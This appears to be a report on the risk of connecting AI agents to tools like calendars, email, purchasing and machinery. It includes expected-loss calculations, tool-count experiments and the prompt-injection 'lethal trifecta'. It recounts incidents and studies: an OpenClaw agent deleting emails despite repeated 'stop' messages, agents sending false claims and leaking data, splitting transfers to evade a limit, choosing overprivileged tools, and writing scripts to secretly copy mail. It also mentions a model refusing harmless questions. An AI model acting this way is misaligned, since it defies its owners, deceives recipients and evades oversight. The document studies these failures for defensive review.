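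A tester can easily miss a harmful action. In one attempt, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply to the customer, its choice of actions and their order all passed the test. The error appeared only in the final records, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across all the systems, 650 attempts contained an acceptable reply but failed the task. Testers who judge an agent by its messages will therefore overestimate how well it works, and should check the calendar, the account or the machine itself.

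Rabanser and colleagues looked for four kinds of violation in τ-bench: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get round a policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the newest models committed markedly fewer. This evidence is thin because it comes from 26 airline tasks and a language model decided what counted as a violation. In Sierra's banking tests, many models carried out the right actions but added others that the customer had not asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card.

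All these tests use invented records and simulated customers. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* the testers reset the records before each attempt, and a conversation ends after 30 turns or 20 minutes, so an error cannot grow over several weeks. Errors also don't affect real people, such as a supplier who turns away other work because of a mistaken order or someone who leaves home because of a wrong message. Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. Other researchers found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, and accuracy improved significantly when Rabanser and colleagues removed them. A simulation can show that an agent can make a certain mistake, and it can help a buyer compare two agents. The failure rate it produces is a starting point that the organisation needs to correct with trials on its own work.

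### Newer models fail less often

There is good evidence that all these figures will soon be out of date. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra failed to answer consistently in 16.6% of the groups and GPT-6.2 Astra in 7.6%. For Anthropic's Claude Fable, the figure fell from 50.3% in version 5.1 to 26.3% in version 5.2. On Sierra's banking tasks, the best single-try score doubled between March and December 2026, although Sierra and Artificial Analysis may have run the test slightly differently.

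Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and reached a less encouraging conclusion, that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Their score for consistent outcomes is designed to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time gets the same score as one that fails at it 90% of the time. A model could therefore make far fewer mistakes without becoming much more consistent by this measure. The number of mistakes matters more to whoever is harmed by them, but consistency still matters to anyone who has to plan around an agent, because occasional failures are harder to prepare for than regular ones.

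A newer or larger model is not always more dependable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's mid-priced Gemini 4 Neon was more consistent than its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 trailed the smaller Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

The number of failures also depends on how much people use the agent. Suppose a new model cuts the assistant's failure rate from 0.3% to 0.1%, and the manager responds by raising its workload from 50 actions a day to 300. Expected failures rise from 55 a year to 110. Something similar may be happening across the industry. The monthly downloads in Stein's count grew about 175-fold in 13 months, and no result cited here shows failure rates falling by nearly as much. But nobody has counted the resulting failures, so it is unknown whether total harm has risen.

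The objection is sound for a manager who installs a better model without changing its workload or what it can control, because she gets the full benefit of the lower failure rate. It is a weaker argument for adding an actuator, because the new connection gives the agent more actions to get wrong and may make each error more harmful. Experiments that vary the number of tools suggest that the connection may also change the failure rate itself, so a rate measured before the connection should be measured again afterwards.

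## Calculating what one more actuator adds to the risk

An agent's most dangerous actuator can be the one it uses most accurately, because the failure rate is only one of four factors in the yearly loss. The others are how often the agent uses the actuator, the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and the average cost of those errors. Multiplying the four gives a rough estimate that a reviewer can compare with what connecting the actuator saves each year.

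### The expected-loss formula

For one actuator, the formula is

expected yearly loss = actions per year × failure rate × share of errors not caught × average loss

and the agent's total is the sum over all its actuators. The first two factors give the number of wrong actions a year. The third leaves out errors that a person, a spending cap or a safety device stops before they do harm. The last is the average loss from the errors that get through, which may differ from the average over all errors. If a supervisor checks every order above $10,000, for example, the errors that get through will mostly be small.

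The figures below are assumed, for an agent that works for a company managing several blocks of flats.

| Actuator | Actions a year | Failure rate | Errors not caught | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 5,000 | 0.5% | 100% | $20 | $500 |
| Email | 5,000 | 0.2% | 100% | $200 | $2,000 |
| Purchasing | 500 | 0.2% | 100% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Machine settings | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
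| Total | 20,500 | | | | $17,500 |

The agent makes 25 calendar mistakes a year and only one mistake with a machine setting. The table assumes that an interlock, which blocks dangerous machine states whatever command arrives, stops 99 of every 100 wrong settings. Machine settings still account for 57% of the expected loss, although their failure rate is one-fiftieth of the calendar's. Halving the share of wrong settings that get past the interlock would save $5,000 a year, compared with $250 for halving the failure rate of the calendar, the actuator with the most errors.

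The largest row also relies on the least certain figures. Suppose a tester has tried 1,000 machine settings without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would raise the expected loss from $10,000 a year to $300,000. The interlock's 1% is just as hard to check, because on these figures a wrong setting gets past it about once a century. The calculation is therefore worth doing twice, once with the best estimate and once with the worst rate that the tests haven't ruled out. If the manager would make the same decision either way, she doesn't need a more precise figure.

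### Why an average can mislead

Machine settings will cause no loss in about 99 years out of 100 and a $1 million loss in the other, which averages $10,000 a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such accident is about 10%. Calendar losses are much steadier, usually between $400 and $600 a year.

Suppose that connecting the agent to the machines saves $15,000 a year. On average the company gains $5,000, but if it has only $300,000 in reserve, it also accepts a 1% chance of bankruptcy every year. A large company with hundreds of similar buildings could treat the same average loss as an ordinary running cost, provided one fault could not affect many buildings at once. That condition would fail if all the buildings used the same model and a new version misread the same kind of note everywhere.

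For any actuator that could cause a loss the organisation can't absorb, the reviewer should record the largest plausible loss and its probability next to the average loss. Injuries also need a separate entry. Converting them into dollars lets the reviewer add them to other losses, but it can make an unacceptable danger look like a modest expense.

### When one actuator affects another

No row in the table can have a negative value, so adding a row cannot lower the total unless the other rows change. They often do, because what an agent does with one actuator becomes the input to another.

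Suppose the agent consults its own calendar when it books contractors. The table lists 25 wrong calendar entries a year at $20 each. If one in five now leads to a wrong order costing $5,000, the calendar mistakes cost another $25,000 a year, which is more than all the losses in the table combined. The extra loss comes from the link between the two actuators, even though neither has become less accurate, so a reviewer who assessed the calendar and the purchasing tool separately would miss it.

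Models often accept what their tools return, so an agent may act on a wrong entry even when it could have noticed the error. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave four recent models search results that pointed to a particular unreliable answer. The models adopted that answer in 49% to 59% of the cases where they saw it. Even when a model had answered the question correctly without the search tool, it switched to the unreliable answer in 33% to 40% of cases. The test used only 90 questions and involved search rather than calendars, so the rates may not carry over to office work.

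One action can also affect a later one through the state it leaves behind. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated shopping, messaging and finance applications. In one task, the shopping cart already held a banana from an earlier session. The agent added the items it had been asked to buy and checked out without looking at the cart, so it bought the banana too. Li and colleagues found that models often assume they are starting from an empty state. An agent that can add items to a cart but cannot pay does no harm by leaving one there, but once it gets a payment tool, it can buy the leftover item by mistake in a later session.

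A reviewer checking pairs of actuators for such links has to look in both directions. A wrong calendar entry may cause a wrong order, and a wrong order may put a delivery in the calendar that displaces a real appointment. With n actuators there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, because each actuator can affect n − 1 others. Four actuators make 12 pairs and five make 20, so the fifth adds eight. With ten actuators, there are 90 pairs to check.

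Most of these pairs are harmless. A calendar and a tool that changes the colour of a spreadsheet may never affect each other. The number of pairs therefore measures the work of checking them, but it is a poor measure of the risk. A single dangerous pair can add more risk than the other 89 combined, and some dangers appear only when three capabilities are combined.

### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

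Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the best-known dangerous combination of capabilities in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and can communicate with the outside world.

The theft works because a language model receives its user's request, a web page and an incoming email as one stream of text, and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from anyone else's. The mailbox assistant in OWASP's scenario had all three parts: the attacker's email was the untrusted content, the mailbox held the private data, and the "send" function let the data out.

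This kind of theft works only if an agent can read private data, is exposed to hostile content, and can send data out. An agent that reads private files and hostile web pages but can't send anything out may be fooled without leaking, and one that can browse and send but holds no secrets has nothing to leak. The same new tool can therefore add very different amounts of risk to different agents. An outgoing message tool makes the theft possible if the agent already has the other two parts, but adds only one more route if it already has all three.

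The missing part can be a data source rather than an actuator. Connecting a read-only folder of contracts to an agent that browses and sends email completes the combination. Outside communication is also easy to overlook because, as Willison points out, loading an image or offering the user a link can carry data out. A single connection can supply all three parts. An MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read public bug reports, open private projects and publish proposed changes. An attacker could obtain private code by filing a bug report that contained instructions for the agent.

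By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of examples of such attacks, on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that let data out. But a vendor can block only the routes in its own product, and a user who combines one company's mailbox tool with another's browser creates a combination that neither company has examined. Willison advises people who mix tools to avoid the combination altogether. He also doubts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying.

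This advice is hard to follow for an office assistant, because an ordinary mailbox already contains all three parts. The rule also addresses only data theft, so an agent that lacks one of the parts may still be dangerous in other ways. For example, a hostile web page can make an agent place a fraudulent order as long as the agent reads untrusted content and has a purchasing tool.

### How the number of tools affects the failure rate

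Each new tool also gives the agent another option to choose by mistake. Researchers measure this effect by keeping the tasks the same and changing only the number of tools.

In the largest such experiment, *GatewayBench*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 150 ordinary tasks in customer records, finance and travel, and added up to 1,500 unrelated tools. The added tools had real names and descriptions but returned an error when called. Four software products showed the model the full list of tools at every step. Their results below are averages over those four products.

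*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used 150 tasks to compare a hand-picked set of about eight tools with a catalogue of 1,168. *Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) ran three small open models on 119 tasks, first with all 42 tools and then with the two or three that a separate program selected for each task.

| Experiment | Model | Success with fewer tools | Success with more tools |
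|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 75.3% (none added) | 65.3% (1,500 added) |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 87.2% (none added) | 83.3% (1,500 added) |
| Kamiński and colleagues | MiniMax-M3 | 44.0% (about 8) | 36.0% (1,168) |
| Rai | Nemotron-3-Nano | 56.3% (about 3) | 36.1% (42) |
| Rai | Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% (about 3) | 86.6% (42) |
| Rai | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.4% (about 3) | 85.7% (42) |

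More tools hurt the weaker models most. Nemotron lost 20 percentage points with only 42 tools, whereas GPT-5.4 lost four with 1,500 and almost nothing with 1,000. Differences of a few points are uncertain. Zheng and colleagues ran each test only once. With one of the four products, GPT-5.4's score went from 89.3% to 84.0%, back to 89.3% and then down to 78.0% as the number of tools rose. Each MiniMax figure has a margin of error of about eight points. Rai's selection program left out a tool that the task needed in three of the 119 cases, which may help explain why Qwen did slightly worse with the short list.

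Other tests also suggest that better models cope with long tool lists. In *ComplexMCP*, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once they had more than 300 tools, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 were largely unaffected. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 performed consistently with 10 to 128 tools. In *InData* (2025), a data analysis test, small models did better with only the tools in the worked solution, but large models did better with all 100, perhaps because the extra tools allowed other ways to reach the answer.

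Some figures that are easy to quote don't isolate the effect of the number of tools. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in scenarios with seven. The seven-tool scenarios were different and harder, so the number of tools may explain little of the fall.

An extra tool can be useful enough to justify some wrong choices. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) had a search program rank 370 functions for each of 120 requests and showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 either the top one or the top five. The model had to choose exactly one. The search ranked the right function first for 78 requests. In those cases, the model could not choose wrongly from the list of one, but it chose wrongly about 5% of the time from the list of five. Over all 120 requests, however, the longer list led to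 the right choice more often, 73.3% of the time against 65.0%, because it was more likely to include the right function. Many of the functions were near-duplicates, so some choices counted as wrong might have worked.

These experiments provide little evidence about harm. Kamiński and colleagues found that agents mostly failed by stopping too early or never reaching the tool they needed. The agents called the right tool on the wrong server in only 0.2% of runs, and filling the list with tools of the same name barely changed that rate. When a forbidden destructive tool was available, they used it in 75 of 8,496 runs, or 0.9%. At that rate, 5,000 such tasks a year would lead to about 44 destructive actions.

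For a capable model, one more irrelevant tool probably has too small an effect to measure. Changing the software around the model can matter far more. When Zheng and colleagues moved GPT-5.1 from OpenAI's Agents SDK to OpenClaw, another program for running agents, its success rate with 1,500 extra tools was 80.7%, higher than its rate in the Agents SDK with no extra tools. But a new actuator is rarely irrelevant. People add one because it suits the agent's work, so it often overlaps with the tools the agent already has.

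### An ideal decision-maker and a real agent

There is a simple argument against the claim that each added actuator raises risk. A decision-maker who always picks the best option can ignore a new one that is worse than the rest. The best choice from the longer list is therefore at least as good as the best choice from the shorter one:

best of (old options + new option) ≥ best of (old options)

The inequality holds for someone who judges every option correctly, can consider them without time or effort, and is the only one who can use them. The last condition fails whenever an attacker can steal a credential or plant instructions. Even a perfect decision-maker might then be better off without a payment tool, because the attacker could use it too.

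Real agents also use options they don't need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios, each with six tools that could all do the job. Three had only the permissions the job required, and three had more, such as administrator access or the power to skip a safety check. Six of the eleven models used a more powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the limited ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%.

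The problem got worse when the researchers made the limited tools return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, that more permissions would not fix. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. An unnecessary permission may therefore look harmless in a test where everything works but cause trouble when a server is slow.

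Giving a model its first actuator can change how it treats a rule. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same requests with and without a tool for transferring money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum. In one example, a model refused to send $2,000 when it had no tool, but sent $1,000 twice when it had one. Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules when it could only write, but with the tool it broke them or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. Mistral 7B did so in 0% to 76% of cases with the tool, though it recommended violations in up to 18% of cases without it. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so these percentages can't be used to predict how often a new agent would break the rules. But the experiment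 shows why a reviewer shouldn't assume that an agent will follow a rule just because it can state the rule correctly in a chat.

An actuator is worth giving to a fallible agent only if its benefit exceeds the expected loss from using it. Dividing each assumed yearly loss in the table by the number of actions per year gives an expected loss of 10 cents per calendar change, 40 cents per email, $10 per purchase and $1 per machine setting. The purchasing tool has a smaller yearly loss than the machine controller only because the agent uses it less. If the agent saves $6 of a clerk's time on each order, the purchasing tool loses money however many orders the agent places.

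### When an added actuator lowers risk

An added actuator can lower the total only by shrinking or removing another row. It can do this by replacing a broader actuator, undoing or stopping wrong actions, or taking over a step where people's errors do more harm.

Stein rates general-purpose action tools as doing the most to widen what an agent can do, and narrow ones as doing less. Replacing a browser with a tool that orders only from approved suppliers, up to $500 at a time, removes most of the ways in which a purchase can go wrong. But if the agent keeps the browser as a backup, the company has added a tool without removing one, and the results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent would turn to the browser when the new tool fails.

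A tool that cancels orders lowers the average loss in the purchasing row. Suppose it cuts the cost of a wrong order from $5,000 to $2,000, saving $3,000 a year. The tool also needs its own row, because the agent may cancel a good order. If that happens once every two years and costs $1,000 each time, the expected loss is $500 a year, so the company is still $2,500 a year better off. A tool that stops a machine needs more care, because stopping can be dangerous. If a pump stops halfway through a disinfection, the water may be unsafe while everyone believes the job is done.

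Replacing a person with an agent removes that person's errors from the total, but it may also remove their checks on other people's mistakes, so the reviewer has to count both. Suppose a clerk types in the same 500 orders a year and gets three wrong, and each wrong order costs $5,000. The agent gets only one wrong, which saves $10,000 in typing errors. But colleagues also send in four mistaken requests a year, and the clerk questions three of them. Four wrong orders therefore go out under the clerk, three from typing errors and one from a bad request. An agent that questions none of the requests lets through all four and adds its own error, making five, so the company is worse off even though the agent types more accurately.

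When a company adds an actuator and removes nothing, it is therefore reasonable to start by assuming that risk rises. Anyone who argues for an exception should be able to name the row whose value falls and say by how much.

### More authority for an existing actuator: the Boeing 737 MAX

Risk can also rise without a new actuator if someone lets an existing one do more, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The software involved followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but investigators recorded in detail what its makers assessed and what they missed.

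The aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added a program called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. After test flights in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect, and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so the movements could add up.

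The system used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring its angle to the oncoming air. The larger movement did not change that sensor's failure rate in the formula, but it increased the potential loss from each failure.

Boeing's estimate of how many failures pilots would catch was also wrong. According to a September 2019 safety report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It applied the same class to the larger movement because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter the problem. In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabiliser but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. A false reading also sets off other warnings, including a shaking control column and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree,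 so the tests did not show how pilots would respond to everything at once.

Some of the people who might have questioned the assessment did not know about the change. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, certification documents detailing the larger movement. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

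On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's transport safety committee found that an angle-of-attack sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high, and that MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The committee listed nine contributing factors, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and missing maintenance records, so Boeing's decision to let MCAS move the stabilizer further than first designed was only part of the cause. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after another false sensor reading activated MCAS.

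A company makes the same kind of change when it raises an agent's spending limit from $500 to $5,000 or lets a calendar assistant edit everyone's entries instead of one person's. The tool list stays the same, so a review triggered only by new tools will miss the change. The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS. The system now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column.

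## Agents that manage calendars and send messages

Calendar and email tools combine harmless operations with costly ones, so a reviewer has to judge the operations one at a time.

### What write access to a calendar permits

Some services let an owner connect a calendar with read-only access. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives Google Calendar as an example. With write access, an agent can typically create, move and cancel entries, change their text, and add or remove guests.

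When an agent adds a guest to a calendar event, the calendar program usually emails the guest the event's title, time, place and description, and sends another notice if the agent moves or cancels the event. An agent with calendar access can therefore write to anyone whose address it knows, even if it has no email tool.

An agent that manages a calendar can also reveal private information by accident. Suppose a manager's calendar entry for a contractor's visit includes the note "get a second quote, he overcharged last time". The note stays private while the entry has no guests, but if the agent invites the contractor so that he has the right time, he receives the note too.

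A wrong time in an invitation is easier to correct than one in an email, because moving the event usually updates every guest's calendar, but this doesn't help a guest who has already booked a train. Cancelling an event by mistake is worse, because the agent has to invite everyone again and some guests may have made other plans.

### Time zones, recurring events and delegated calendars

Many calendar errors appear only in certain weeks. A call at 3 p.m. in London is at 10 a.m. in New York for most of the year. But American clocks go forward two or three weeks before British ones, so for part of March the call is at 11 a.m. in New York. The same happens for a week in autumn. An agent that always subtracts five hours is therefore wrong for three or four weeks a year, and a test in June won't reveal the error.

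A recurring event is a single entry that produces many meetings. Anyone who changes it has to choose whether to change one meeting, that meeting and all later ones, or the whole series. Suppose a contractor can't make the June boiler inspection and the agent cancels the whole monthly series. The June calendar looks right, and nobody expects another visit until July, so the error goes unnoticed for a month. Deleting a series can also remove its past entries, which may be the only record that earlier inspections took place.

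On a delegated calendar, one person manages entries on behalf of another. If a technician writes "please move my four o'clock", an agent with access to three people's calendars has to work out whose appointment to move. Owners can also hide the details of private entries, so the agent can see that an hour is taken but not whether it is for a hospital appointment or a reminder to buy milk. A human assistant would probably ask. Claude Opus 4.6's 46% score on ambiguous requests in CAR-bench suggests that models are less reliable at asking.

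### Why a sent message is hard to correct

Sending an email puts a copy on a computer that the sender doesn't control. Gmail's "undo" button works only because Gmail waits a few seconds before sending, and the recall functions in office mail systems work mainly between colleagues. Otherwise, the sender can only send a correction and hope that the recipient reads it before acting on the first message.

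A message also carries the authority of the account's owner. A tenant who reads "you may keep a dog" in an email from the office has good reason to think the landlord has agreed. The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, whom Willison quotes, argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and "should be treated by the law as such". They were commenting on a German ruling that made Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. Their argument is about what the law should be, so it doesn't settle whether a court would hold a landlord to every promise an agent makes. A company that connects an agent to its mailbox should still expect recipients to treat the agent's messages as the company's own.

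Anyone who steals an agent's credentials gains the agent's authority. Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning that outsiders could read the credentials stored in badly configured installations of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. They could then impersonate the owner to the owner's contacts.

### Ranking email and calendar operations

The table runs roughly from the cheapest errors to the most expensive. It assumes one mistake at a time and no attacker.

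| Operation | Typical error | How to undo it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Misunderstands a message | Read it again | None until someone acts on the misunderstanding |
| Drafting | Writes a wrong reply | Edit or discard the draft | A few minutes, if a person checks it |
| Changing an entry without guests | Records the wrong time | Change it back | A missed appointment |
| Archiving | Hides a message that needs an answer | Search for it and move it back | A missed deadline |
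| Deleting | Removes a message the owner needs | Restore it from the bin, often within about 30 days | Permanent loss after that |
| Moving or cancelling a meeting with guests | Sends people a wrong time or cancellation | Send a new notice | Every guest's lost time |
| Sending or inviting | Gives outsiders false or private information | Send a correction | Whatever the recipients did in the meantime |

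Archiving can be more dangerous than its place in the table suggests, because nothing prompts the owner to look for a message that has left the inbox. Drafting is low-risk only while someone reads the drafts, and a manager who has approved 50 good ones may stop reading them. The largest increase in risk still comes between drafting and sending. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, likewise considers inbox access useful but warns against letting Claude send without approval.

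An attacker changes which operations are most dangerous. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) rated deleting a meeting as a minor harm because the user can easily reschedule it. They rated stealing calendar events as severe and stealing emails as critical. Reading is therefore the safest operation only when the agent can't pass on what it reads, and is otherwise one of the most dangerous.

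### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

The best-known email accident involved deleting messages. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, used OpenClaw to sort a small test inbox, and by her account it worked well for weeks. In February 2026 she connected her real inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced.

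The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said that her inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

The agent then began deleting emails. Yue's screenshots show commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and ended its processes there. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

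Almost all of this rests on Yue's own account. TechCrunch reported in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what happened to her inbox. The screenshots she posted support her account of the commands and the ignored messages, but she is the only source for the weeks of success and the explanation involving compaction.

She wasn't certain of the explanation either. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's settings, but might have missed one. Compaction could explain why the agent no longer had the instruction to wait, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent went from making suggestions to deleting emails.

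When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply is weak evidence of what was in the agent's context while it was deleting emails.

A later account also exaggerated the incident. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, told a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). The agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. Email services often keep trashed messages for about a month, so Yue may have been able to restore many of them.

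Even if she recovered everything, how the accident happened should concern anyone who connects an agent to a mailbox. Weeks of tests on a small inbox could not reveal the failure, because only a large inbox triggers it. Her ban on deleting was only a sentence in the conversation, while the agent's credential allowed deletion throughout. A credential without that permission would have prevented the deletions even after the agent lost the sentence. Her first attempts to stop the agent were also only text for it to read, although commenters cited by 3DTested said that OpenClaw would have obeyed a plain "stop".

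*OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026) reports that another agent went wrong after its software had compressed the conversation. The agent, an OpenAI research model, wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address but never ran them.

Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails* shows the behaviour Yue wanted. Claude sorts 847 emails by sender, lists what it has left alone and asks before deleting anything. A user can check a list of senders in a minute or two, but not 847 emails. If an airline sends both advertisements and tickets from one address, a ticket could still end up in the bin.

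### Outreach emails from AI Village

AI Village is a long-running public experiment by Sage, a US non-profit. It gives each agent a computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a group chat, and sets the agents open-ended goals. People rarely step in. Sage says it sends the agents a message at the start of a goal and between one and four more during the week.

Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in autumn 2025. The agents' goals included reducing global poverty and making a popular puzzle game. Most of the emails contained false statements, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

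The agents had built a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the charity Heifer International declined to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but falsely added that it had "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received a rejection of its own and recorded it correctly, but over dozens of emails it came to describe the tool as validated by Heifer and "deploying globally".

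When promoting the game, most of the models were accurate at first but began making false claims after five to ten emails. A supervisor who checked only the first five would have approved the accurate ones and missed many of the false ones. The number of emails also mattered. GPT-5 made similar false claims but sent only seven emails, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones.

Hundreds of people were accidentally protected from these messages because the agents had invented their addresses, but a better model could find real ones. On Christmas Day the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses the project's logs to reconstruct what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 found a working address for Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, and sent him a long thank-you note. It had thanked two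 other well-known programmers in the previous half hour. Pike responded with a furious public post.

The note to Pike would probably have passed a test of accuracy, but the harm came from writing to a stranger at all. Willison objected to the organisers letting agents send unsolicited email without human review. Some people also blamed Anthropic because the note was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

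Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that the emails had probably wasted little time but that people had reacted worse than the team expected. The team then told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and he acknowledged that it should have done so sooner. Willison first thought it would be better to disable the agents' email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere, so the organisers would need the instruction even if they disabled the accounts.

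### The *Agents of Chaos* study

People mostly leave the agents in AI Village alone. For two weeks in early 2026, Shapira and colleagues instead had 20 AI researchers talk to six agents and try to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. They had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line.

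Several of the failures involved email:

- **Deleting.** A researcher who did not own the agent Ash told it a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so after asking her twice it wiped its own email setup. This cut off its access to the account, and its owner had to reinstall the software. The email was still in the online mailbox.
- **Reading.** Another researcher claimed to have an urgent problem, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails with senders and subjects. Most had nothing to do with him. It then gave him the full text of nine emails unrelated to him.
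- **Forwarding.** An agent called Jarvis refused to give a researcher the social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number still in it. The researchers had invented the number and the rest of the owner's details.
- **Sending.** After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner described an invented emergency and accused a named person of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to all its contacts, and within minutes several participants were asking about it.

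In another test, a researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages. The two agents kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is roughly the length of a short novel, and it is cheap to produce. The same loop could do far more harm if each reply went to a customer.

Shapira and colleagues looked for anything that would go wrong, and say they did not try to estimate failure rates. They tried some attacks several times before one worked, and did not record every attack that failed. The agents also resisted many attacks, including more than 14 variations of a request that carried fake signs of authority. The study shows that these failures can happen with real email accounts, so a reviewer can use it as a list of things to test.

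### Message floods and wrong recipients

Personal agents have caused similar trouble without anyone trying to break them. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, used OpenClaw in January 2026 to email himself a news digest every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, he told Bloomberg (*OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, The Star, 2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, answered that the software was "simply not done yet" and meant for technically skilled people who understood the risks.

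Boyd's experience supports the claim that an added actuator raises risk, since the trouble began after he added one. But it is one person's report and doesn't establish what caused the flood of messages. A fault that repeats a news digest 500 times would fill one inbox, whereas the messaging tool could also reach everyone in Boyd's address book.

Shane Mac, a chief executive, gave a personal finance agent read-only access to his bank accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, it instead posted his balances and largest expenses in "Exec-team", a channel in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that Mac had connected Slack to another agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. The agents also shared one cloud computer,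 according to Ancell (2026) in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*.

The leak involved no attacker, but it required both the bank connection and the Slack connection. Each connection could have seemed reasonable on its own, and the finance agent could not move money. Mac later disconnected everything. When agents share connections, a reviewer who checks tools in pairs has to include pairs in which each tool belongs to a different agent.

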